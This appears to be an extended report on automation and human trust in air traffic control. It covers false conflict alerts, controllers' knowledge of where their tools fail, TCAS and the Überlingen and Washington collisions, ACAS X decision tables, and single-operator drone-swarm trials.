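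*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether false alerts lead controllers to ignore real ones, using radar records of 497 live alerts at five control facilities. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones or respond late, and those facilities had no more losses of separation.

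The study is reassuring because it covers controllers handling real traffic, with real consequences. But it includes only five facilities, which may differ in ways that hide an effect. Controllers also often found the conflict themselves and acted before the alert appeared. When alerts only confirm what controllers already know, half of them can be wrong without doing much harm. Wrong alerts would do more harm if controllers stopped searching for conflicts, as they tend to when they rely on a detector.

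Other studies found different rates, partly because they counted differently. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in en route centres were nuisances. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. A controller may do nothing because the alert has already ended or an earlier clearance has dealt with the problem, so a lack of response does not necessarily show distrust.

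*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports the worst case, from the upper airspace of a West African centre, where experts reviewed 315 alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 of them false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time but would have missed the two real ones. Wickens and colleagues studied facilities where about half the alerts were real, so their finding offers little reassurance about a system like this.

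### Learning where a tool fails

Experienced controllers trust some alerts more than others, a difference that an average error rate does not capture. Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and held roughly hour-long discussions with 12 of them. In *Trustworthy AI*, they describe how controllers learn the "contours" of a tool, meaning the situations in which it deserves more or less trust.

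One controller recalled a tool that showed many possible conflicts for an aircraft about to climb, at least half of which never became conflicts. The skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was right about 90 per cent of the time and knew where to be careful, having "been caught out here before". These figures are impressions, but the accounts show that people can work with an imperfect tool when its mistakes follow a pattern.

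Knowing when a tool makes mistakes can help a controller a lot. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and all its mistakes occur when one aircraft is slowly catching up with another, a situation that makes up 4 per cent of the traffic. A controller who knows this can catch every mistake by checking only those cases carefully, while one who knows only that the tool is "98 per cent accurate" has to check everything or risk missing mistakes.

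Controllers also learn by swapping tips about tools within their watch, the regular group they work in, and different watches may use the same tool differently. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt, and draw on what they know about how it works. Their training also teaches them never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

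These studies explain how controllers manage trust but do not test whether controllers do this well. A controller can describe the weaknesses in a tool that have caused trouble before and be unaware of others, much as Willems and Truitt's controllers did not notice that monitoring had reduced their awareness. To check the controllers' accounts, researchers would have to compare the weaknesses they name with a log of the tool's mistakes.

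### What happens when the tool changes

An update that reduces a tool's errors can still make the team less safe if the remaining errors occur where controllers don't know to check. Suppose an update to the tool above fixes its mistakes on slow catch-ups and cuts its error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The remaining mistakes now occur when aircraft descend through a strong wind. Controllers who have not heard about the change keep checking the catch-ups and trust the tool elsewhere. They caught every mistake before the update, but now they miss all the remaining ones, which make up 1 case in 100.

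How fast controllers relearn depends on how often they see the tool fail. In Britain they must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector. A controller who worked only that minimum and received ten suggestions an hour would see 140 a month. If the tool made 1 mistake in 1,000 suggestions, this controller would see a mistake about every seven months. A watch of 15 such controllers would see about two a month between them, so they could learn much faster by swapping tips, as they already do. With monthly updates, though, even the whole watch might see too few mistakes to recognise a pattern before the next version arrived.

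No one seems to have directly tested frequent tool updates in air traffic control. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe trust in tools as volatile and say that development, training and daily use all help to sustain it. An update would therefore require some retraining even if it improved the tool's average performance. A provider could replay traffic through the new version, both to recheck cases where the old version failed and to look for new failures, and tell controllers the results before they used it.

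The same difficulty affects a proposal from the MUFASA team. Westin and colleagues suggest a tool that first copies each controller's style, then gradually shifts towards better solutions as trust grows. This might win acceptance and teach controllers new methods. But it would also rely on controllers' trust in one way of working to get them to accept another, and the tool would change while they were still learning its limits.

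### What an explanation adds, and what it costs

Explaining why a machine has suggested something could shorten this learning. One controller told Procter, whose article Stuff republished in 2026, that an agent making suggestions would be interesting "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Procter concluded that controllers must be able to understand a suggestion quickly enough to decide whether to use it.

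Procter and colleagues had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon, the Project Bluebird agents that took the trainee exam, direct simulated traffic. When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen highlighted the others that the agent was taking into account. Falcon's screen also displayed its complete plans. Hawk decides only one clearance at a time, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of its recent instructions.

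The highlights helped controllers find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the controllers objected that the second was only 12 knots faster. At that rate the gap shrinks by 1 nautical mile every five minutes, so Hawk was needlessly cautious. In another case, the controllers could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. Falcon's plans showed more, but one controller called them "a lot to interpret".

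Understanding an agent better did not always make controllers trust it more. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, controllers grew more negative about it. They could also distrust an agent that behaved safely and was easy to follow if it fell short of their professional standards. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers only watched the agents and did not have to act on what they saw.

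MAHALO's displays had a similar effect. Fuller explanations did not make controllers accept more advice overall, and the trend was slightly toward accepting less. When the screen showed the intended passing distance, a controller who wanted a wider margin could see exactly what to object to. Westin and colleagues had expected explanations to increase acceptance, but came to think that explanations should help controllers make an informed decision, whether that is to accept or reject the advice. That is the better aim, because an explanation that made controllers accept more advice of every kind would also make them accept more bad advice.

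Earlier research that Westin and colleagues review found that a well-designed explanation can persuade people while hiding the automation's errors. An explanation is useful as a check only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. A highlighted list of relevant aircraft can do this, because a controller may notice that one is missing. A sentence saying that the suggested level is free of conflict would read the same whether or not the program had missed an aircraft.

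Explanations also take time to read. In the Swedish follow-up to MUFASA, nine trainees used either a basic display or one that showed more about the aircraft in conflict. They found the richer display easier to understand but more cluttered, and it made no difference to how many suggestions they accepted. When the advice was based on a colleague's solution, their median response time rose from 10.2 seconds with the basic display to 13.3 seconds with the richer one. With so few trainees, the increase could be due to chance. If it is real, a controller who received 60 such suggestions an hour would spend about three more minutes on them.

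The right amount of detail therefore depends on when the controller will look at it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another experimental agent, with a replay that lets instructors and controllers step through each conflict and see which strategy the agent chose. The replay is intended for training and for review after a session, because that much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine work. On duty, a controller might see only the relevant aircraft and call up the full plan when something looked wrong.

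## Whom should pilots obey when a machine and a controller disagree?

When a machine advises a controller, the controller settles any disagreement before instructing the pilots. But TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, instructs pilots directly, and in the last minute before a possible collision its instruction may conflict with the controller's. The international rule is to follow TCAS. Regulators made that rule clear only after 71 people died in a collision over southern Germany in 2002, when one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

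### How TCAS chooses a command

TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the change in distance from one reply to the next gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed.

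According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German investigation of the 2002 collision, TCAS recalculates every second how long two aircraft have until they meet. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew when 48 seconds remain and gives a command when 35 seconds remain, provided the aircraft are also on course to pass too close in height. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each would get the warning 12 nautical miles apart and the command at 8.75. TCAS also reacts when another aircraft comes within a set distance, because time alone would be a poor guide when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots, for example, are still three minutes from meeting.

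The warning is a traffic advisory, spoken as "traffic, traffic". Pilots should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but must not manoeuvre because of the warning alone. A resolution advisory may follow, typically a command to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS never commands a turn, because it measures the direction of other aircraft only roughly.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". TCAS can later increase the commanded rate of climb or descent to 2,500 feet a minute, or reverse the command. It announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

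Designers assume that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds and accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity. An aircraft in level flight then needs about 3 more seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute. In the 35 seconds available, it moves about 700 feet up or down. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. If only one complies and the other stays level, they pass about 700 feet apart. But if one crew flies the wrong way at the same rate, they gain no vertical separation.

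### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, where the Zurich control centre managed the airspace.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while a colleague rested, which managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus was approaching a nearby airport. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines for maintenance, and the work had also disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

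The BFU reconstructed what happened next from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain starts to descend about two seconds later | |
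| 33 | The copilot points out the command to climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 29 | The crew acknowledge the controller's second instruction | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not notice the report |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | | |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | |

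The controller could not see the TCAS commands. Under the rules, he could not change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a resolution advisory, but the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the command. Both pilots transmitted at once, which garbled the first part of the report, and the Airbus called on the other frequency during the rest. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and had turned back to the Airbus. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

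Either TCAS or the controller could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. EUROCONTROL's simulations for the investigation showed that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve separation, but it would probably have prevented the collision too. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing had the Boeing stayed level. The Boeing also descended because its crew correctly followed TCAS.

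TCAS could in principle have recovered by reversing its commands. But to avoid frequent reversals, the software required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude. Engineers had already developed an improved version of the logic that would have issued a reversal in time to prevent the collision, if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

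### The rule before and after

The Tupolev's crew had conflicting guidance. One passage of their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, while another described visual lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision. ICAO warned against opposite manoeuvres in a mainly technical document, but its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow the command but also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first.

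Training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev operator's programme consisted of classroom lessons, then practical training in an aircraft on the ground, where pilots could not practise flying the manoeuvre.

A near miss in Japan had already exposed the problem. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant to instruct a DC-10. TCAS directed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. In daylight, the 747's captain saw the other aircraft in time to dive beneath it. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people, but nobody died.

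Three months after Überlingen, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller said before, during or after them. EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) gave European crews the same advice that November, and told them to notify the controller as soon as possible. ICAO then changed its procedures. According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight operators, crews must now follow the advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, prevents it. The Swiss regulator BAZL states in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that this duty applies even when the advisory contradicts air traffic control.

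The rule also requires the controller to stop directing an aircraft that is following a resolution advisory. Once the aircraft leaves its clearance to do so, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when the crew report that they are back on their clearance, or when they report that they are returning to it and accept a new one.

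### Crews often fail to comply

Radar data suggest that pilots follow the rule much less reliably than its wording implies. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 resolution advisories lasting at least 8 seconds, from a year of traffic over the busiest part of Europe (about nine million flight hours).

Crews had correctly followed only 38 per cent of the TCAS commands at the 8-second mark, according to *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's summary of the study. In another 58 per cent of cases, they had either not followed the command or flown the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the controllers' and pilots' federations published by IFATCA, put the opposite responses alone at 34 per cent. American radar data also suggest low compliance, at an estimated 41 per cent for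 climb commands and 59 per cent for descend commands.

The 8-second figure makes crews look worse than they are. A pilot who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react needs slightly more than 3 further seconds to reach the required rate, and so is just short of it at 8 seconds. If the aircraft was climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS issued a "descend" command, it would still be climbing slightly after 8 seconds, even though the pilot was responding exactly as designers expect. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed.

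The time an aircraft takes to respond cannot explain all the errors, though. Results improved markedly at 12 seconds, but crews still flew almost a third of the commands incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews often flew commands to climb or descend incorrectly, however long the commands lasted. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots.

In 912 of the 1,084 encounters, only one aircraft received a command, so TCAS depended on one crew's response. In the other 172, both aircraft received one. If each crew has a two-in-three chance of responding correctly, and the chances are independent, both will do so in only 44 per cent of such encounters.

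The danger this causes is harder to measure. Aircraft passed further apart vertically when crews followed the commands than when they did not. But EUROCONTROL cautioned, FlightGlobal reported, that the study was poorly suited to measuring the effect on safety directly because the worst cases were too rare for firm statistics. Most resolution advisories do not precede a collision, and some come when the controller's plan was safe.

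Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute and will level off at 33,000 feet, as cleared, beneath another at 34,000. At 32,500 feet, it is 35 seconds from passing under the other aircraft. TCAS does not account for the clearance, so it projects that the climb will continue to about 33,700 feet and may issue a command. A crew who can see the other aircraft, or who know they are about to level off, may think the command unnecessary.

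Lack of practice probably matters too. The European data contain about one resolution advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year might get one a decade. A pilot survey described in SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered commands to cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30 per cent of the time. The survey estimated that pilots do not follow about 11 per cent of advisories, far below the radar figures. Pilots may count a slow or weak response as compliance, and some may not realise they responded incorrectly.

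The problem has lasted. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) still listed failure to follow resolution advisories among Europe's five main operational hazards.

### Letting the autopilot respond

One remedy is to have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that does this, or guides the pilot through it if the autopilot is off. A second function reduces unnecessary advisories in crowded airspace. According to the aviation news site 50SkyShades, Airbus fitted automatic responses to its A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

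This changes the pilot's role from flying the manoeuvre to supervising it. If the crew do nothing, the aircraft follows the command, which is the better default when only 35 seconds remain. Automating the response also removes the pilot's reaction time. At 1,500 feet a minute, starting the manoeuvre 5 seconds sooner gains about 125 feet.

In a simulator experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs. Automatic responses raised full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the time spent in compliance when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because the aircraft seemed to be heading towards the danger. A training programme also improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

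Automating the response to TCAS would not settle whether pilots should obey it or the controller. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch and pushed the nose down just as TCAS issued a command to climb. They heard the command and discussed it. An automatic climb would have helped only if they had let it continue, but they believed they should follow the controller.

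### Showing the command to the controller

The BFU also recommended sending resolution advisories automatically to controllers. Many aircraft can now do this, and the messages they sent to radar stations supplied the data for the European compliance study. A controller who saw the advisory would know to stop instructing that aircraft, even if the crew were too busy to call, and could start moving other aircraft out of the way.

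At Überlingen, such a display could not have prevented the controller's first instruction, which he finished just as the TCAS commands began. It might have prevented the second, 7 seconds later, but his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so there was a substantial chance that the advisory would have appeared too late. He would also have had to notice it on a busy night. The BFU recommended radar updates at least every 8 seconds, which would have made a timely warning more likely but not certain.

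The main objection is that the display shows what TCAS commanded, while the controller needs to know what the aircraft is doing. If crews often respond late or the wrong way, a controller who sees "climb" and assumes the aircraft is climbing may send a third aircraft into its path. Seeing the display, a controller might also be tempted to intervene when the crew appear to be disobeying, and so recreate the conflict the display was meant to prevent. The display would also blur when responsibility passes. Under the present rule, that happens when the aircraft leaves its clearance, but a controller might see an advisory that the crew never follow.

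These objections are more about how controllers should use the display than whether they should have one. A provider could require controllers to stop instructing an aircraft once the display shows an advisory for it, while keeping them responsible for all other aircraft. This would require a clear, shared rule of the kind pilots lacked in 2002.

### Washington: a warning without a command

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. TCAS issued no resolution advisory, so neither crew had to choose between its command and a controller's.

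The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US accident investigators' final report, describes a night collision between a helicopter and a jet. The controller was handling helicopters and airliners on separate frequencies. The jet was circling to land on a runway whose approach path passed close to the helicopter's route. Almost two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The controller agreed, but the investigators concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

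A conflict alert reached the controller 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, while the alert sounded, he asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the crucial words. The helicopter's instructor again reported traffic in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The NTSB (2026) noted in a presentation on the crews' performance that the controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter.

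The jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, when the jet was 448 feet up. It could not issue a resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses all of them below about 900 feet during descent. It also silences the traffic warning below 400 feet. The rules prohibited the crew from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone, so they could only look for a dark helicopter against the city lights. They pulled up about a second before impact.

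The helicopter had no built-in collision avoidance system. Its crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds ahead, but Army pilots did not usually watch the screens while flying low along the river, and the tablets' audio did not reach their helmets.

Designers stopped TCAS from issuing commands near the ground because early versions issued them to landing aircraft in response to others waiting beside the runway. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these false commands easier to avoid, but nobody lowered the heights below which TCAS issues no commands. A command to descend would still have been dangerous at that height, because at 1,500 feet a minute the jet would have reached the river in 18 seconds. A useful command would have had to make the jet climb or stop descending.

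The NTSB put most of the blame for the Washington collision on the placement of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to act on known risks, and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, not on the silence of TCAS. It also listed the tower's workload and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear as causes, and the limits of both aircraft's warning systems as a contributing factor. But the collision shows that a warning to the controller is a weak substitute for a command to the pilots. The controller had less than half a minute to interpret the alert, choose a response and get it across a busy radio channel.

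### ACAS X and its calculated rules

ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand, including the 100-foot condition that prevented a reversal at Überlingen. For ACAS X, they instead describe how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable each outcome is, and a computer works out the best command for each situation.

The model covers the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any command already in force. It treats future movements as probabilities, since the other aircraft may level off and the crew may respond late. A collision has a very high cost, while an unnecessary command or a reversal has a much smaller one. For each situation *s* and command *a*, the computer calculates

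*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*).

*C* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next. The formula takes the minimum over the commands available then, so it assumes the system will keep making the best choice. The computer starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards. Engineers store the results in tables, and in flight the equipment looks up the command with the lowest expected cost.

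Some invented figures show how this can delay an unnecessary command. Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 10 points to a command. With 35 seconds left, the other aircraft will probably level off, so the risk of collision is 0.05 per cent if the system waits and 0.01 per cent if it gives a command. The average penalty is 5 points for waiting (ignoring the penalty for any later command) and 11 for giving a command, so the system waits. Ten seconds later the other aircraft has not levelled off, and the risks are 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The average penalty is now 200 points for waiting and 20 for giving a command, so the system gives the command.

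The result depends on the probabilities and penalties that engineers choose. If real pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, the system may wait too long. The design therefore still depends on human judgement, but the method applies that judgement consistently across far more situations than anyone could write rules for.

FAA studies cited by the NTSB estimate that the airliner version improves safety by 20 per cent and cuts alerts by 65 per cent. Fewer unnecessary commands might also make crews readier to follow the rest. The standards have existed since 2018, but as of January 2026 no airline was using the system. European regulators accepted it only in March 2025, and no rule requires airlines to replace TCAS. (Other versions are for helicopters and for uncrewed aircraft, which need a way to detect and avoid other traffic.)

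In simulations of the Washington accident, ACAS X would have warned the jet's crew about 8 seconds earlier. With a lower height limit for commands, it cut the risk of a collision by more than 90 per cent. The helicopter version, which is still in development, reduced the risk of a near collision by more than half even with the jet's old TCAS, according to the NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). These figures apply to one set of circumstances, so regulators would need to know how often the system would disrupt safe landings before lowering the limits everywhere.

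### How far the machine's authority extends

The controllers' and pilots' federations generally want people to make the decisions, but both urge crews to obey TCAS. They argue that everyone in an emergency must know who has final authority, which here is a reason to follow the machine. The BFU accepted that a pilot should in principle have the last word, but argued that in the seconds available the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS provides. Controllers are in an even worse position to decide, because they cannot take account of a TCAS command they have not seen when they instruct an aircraft.

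TCAS is a poor precedent for giving a machine charge of a whole sector. It has authority for less than a minute at a time and uses a small set of vertical commands. Its units coordinate directly with each other, and every crew can learn the rule before they need it. A program that issued routine clearances would direct many aircraft for hours, with goals such as saving fuel and meeting exit levels, and people would often have good reasons to overrule it. Even with these advantages, regulators have not got crews to comply with TCAS reliably.

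The rule puts the onboard command above any instruction from the ground, whether it comes from a person or a program. If a ground computer such as the one Erzberger proposed issued an instruction to descend while TCAS issued a command to climb, the crew would have to climb. A program in charge of a sector would therefore need to receive resolution advisories automatically and stop instructing the aircraft concerned. Otherwise it could contradict TCAS, as the Zurich controller did.

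## Swarm trials and machine planners in military air operations

Armed forces have tried giving machines a broader role than TCAS has, with one person directing many uncrewed vehicles or choosing among plans drafted by a machine. These trials are relevant to controllers, who might supervise more aircraft if each needed less attention, or save time if a machine drafted their options.

### How many vehicles can one person manage?

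Researchers who study how people work with robots often start from a simple estimate:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can work alone / time needed to attend to it) + 1.

If a drone can fly for 9 minutes without help and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time, one operator can handle an estimated 10 drones. By the time the operator has attended to each in turn, the first needs help again.

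This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that drones need help one at a time. If all ten stop at once, the last one waits 9 minutes. The estimate also leaves out the time an operator needs to recall what each drone was doing. If that takes another 30 seconds, one person can manage only seven. Other work also lowers the number, so a pilot who spends 60 per cent of the time flying could direct four of the original ten.

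*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a 2007 study that predicted a limit of five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. The commentary puts today's figure at 100.

The larger number is possible because operators can command groups. They choose a "play", a stored plan that several vehicles carry out together, and software works out what each vehicle should do. A play for inspecting a building, for example, might send four drones to the walls and a fifth to the roof. If the play takes one minute to set up and runs for nine minutes, the formula still gives ten, but this now means ten plays of five drones each, so one person can direct 50 drones. Larger groups would raise the total.

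Vehicles that get into trouble may still need individual help. If one operator supervises 100 drones in five groups of 20, and each group needs a minute of attention in every ten, the groups take up half the operator's time. If each drone also needs a minute of individual help every 200 minutes, that takes up the other half. If drones get into trouble twice as often, the operator has 90 minutes of work every hour. The limit then depends mainly on how often vehicles depart from the plan.

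### One commander at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested command by play in its OFFSET programme, which began in 2017 and held its final exercise in November 2021. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), two industrial teams brought more than 300 air and ground vehicles to an urban training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee.

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the vehicles, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the site. A typical command was to survey a building. Software then picked the nearest suitable vehicles, and each planned its own route. The vehicles looked for printed markers that stood for bombs, enemies and useful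 information. Some markers could disable a vehicle by radio, and it then had to return or find a "medic" before continuing.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 vehicles. But in the shift they describe most fully, on 16 November, the commander had 91 real vehicles available and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The total passed 100 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and it counts every vehicle the commander used during the shift, not the number moving at once. The team placed 140 real vehicles at the start of its last shift, but two commanders shared that shift.

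The commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, ran the software that assigned vehicles, and changed drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The human "medic" had to walk among the landed drones to revive them. The exercise therefore shows that one person can give the commands for a large swarm while others help operate it.

To estimate workload, the researchers fitted each commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured room noise. Neural networks trained on data from earlier experiments turned these measurements into scores for mental, physical, speech and listening effort. The researchers combined these with a score for visual effort to estimate total workload every five seconds. They counted a total of 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

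Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached that threshold. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of estimates below the threshold. Excluding the four of the twelve shifts that used only simulated vehicles lowers the share only slightly, to 2.9 per cent.

Overload was much more common at busy times. On 16 November, when the team had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for visitors, overload accounted for 16 per cent of estimates in the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken overload came the next day and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, long enough for the two airliners flying head-on from 60 nautical miles apart to meet.

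The 3 per cent figure is also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took visual effort from a model of a person supervising a single large drone. They used the model's average, so the score would not rise when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Other errors probably exaggerated the workload. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, and at one point the physical score passed 60 although the commander was not working that hard physically.

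Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so newly trained operators might find it harder. A manageable workload also does not mean that the operation is safe. In strong winds on 17 November, one type of drone began falling out of the sky soon after launch. The team could lose a few cheap drones and carry on, but no air traffic provider could accept losing airliners.

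### What overloaded the commanders

Commanders had little to do while a stored mission plan ran normally, but their workload rose when they had to deal with individual vehicles. On 16 November, the first overload came within five minutes of launch, as the commander tried to free drones that were stuck above the launch area. The highest workload score came soon afterwards, as the commander tried to work out which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled.

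Choosing vehicles one by one was slow and easy to get wrong. In one shift, a commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. Commanders normally left this choice to the software, but it did not distinguish between real and simulated vehicles.

Communications failures also made the work harder. The vehicles shared a mobile network that sometimes stopped working, and at one point their reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The longest overload also came during network trouble, before most of that day's real vehicles had flown. The commander's workload therefore depended only loosely on the size of the swarm, much as storms had mattered more than aircraft numbers in NASA's test of automated separation.

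Adding a second commander had mixed results. In the last shift, the two commanders divided their part of the site. One thought this lowered the workload, and that commander's scores never reached overload. The other thought it raised the workload because they had to tell each other about actions near the boundary. Controllers face the same trade-off when they split a sector.

### Congestion over the launch area

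The team could prevent some of the individual problems before take-off. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examines how often drones got in one another's way. The drones relied on satellite positioning, which could be wrong by up to 5 metres, and the launch area was small. The team wanted to launch 240 vehicles, but only 206 would fit at the safe distances it had set.

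The researchers simulated 1,600 missions at two sites, each with 60 drones inspecting 12 buildings. They varied the space between drones on the ground from 2 to 5 metres, and launched the drones either all at once or in up to six waves, 90 seconds apart. A drone that could not find a clear route hovered and tried again, using up its battery.

More space reduced the total time drones spent stuck, with little further benefit beyond 4 metres. Launching in two or three waves usually also helped. But more waves could make congestion worse, and the best number depended on which buildings the drones had to visit. Drones also got in one another's way on the way back, so a late wave could meet an early one.

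The number of times drones got stuck was a misleading measure. It could fall in the worst congestion, because drones that stayed stuck near the launch area never travelled far enough to get stuck elsewhere. Controllers' records can mislead in a similar way, because a simple count of delays makes one very long delay look better than ten short ones.

Brown and Adams then compared the simulator with the real shift on 16 November. In the first minute, real drones got stuck 31 times, against an average of 38 in simulation. The minute-by-minute counts had a correlation of 0.82. For how long drones stayed stuck, the correlation was 0.996, but that probably overstates the simulator's accuracy. Most episodes were short in both cases, so any simulator that reproduced this pattern would score well. The simulator also left out the enemy markers, so it predicted many episodes around a building where the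 real drones had been disabled.

Launching drones in waves is a small-scale version of traffic flow management, while the drones' own route planning keeps them apart. Better planning can therefore reduce a supervisor's workload even if the supervisor works no faster. But unlike an airliner, a drone with no clear route can hover. An airliner in a holding pattern still needs a safe level and enough fuel, so a controller cannot leave it unattended for as long as the commander could leave a stuck drone.

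The published accounts mention no ordinary air traffic over the military site. The drones typically flew 25 to 50 metres above the ground, and when the two industrial teams flew together, each used a separate half of the site. OFFSET therefore did not test how to keep a swarm apart from crewed aircraft.

### Smaller swarms and uncrewed jets in 2026

More recent trials have used fewer vehicles, but some are closer to operational use. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in September 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. According to a minister quoted by Forces News, the first phase of development finished in April, and the Army then received the system. More trials are due in 2026 and 2027.

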